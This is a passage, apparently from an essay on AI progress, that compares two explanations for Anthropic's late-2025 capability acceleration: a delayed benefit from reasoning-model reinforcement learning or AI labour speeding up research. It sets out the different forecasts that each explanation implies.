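Soon after the assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's had no such jump until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same one-time benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three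 of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

The two explanations can both be partly right, since METR thought that factors other than AI assistance played a larger role in late 2025, but they lead to different forecasts. If reinforcement learning caused most of the change, Anthropic's progress should continue at its new, faster rate for as long as the company can find useful new tasks. If AI labour is the main cause and can also produce those tasks, the rate should keep rising through 2027.
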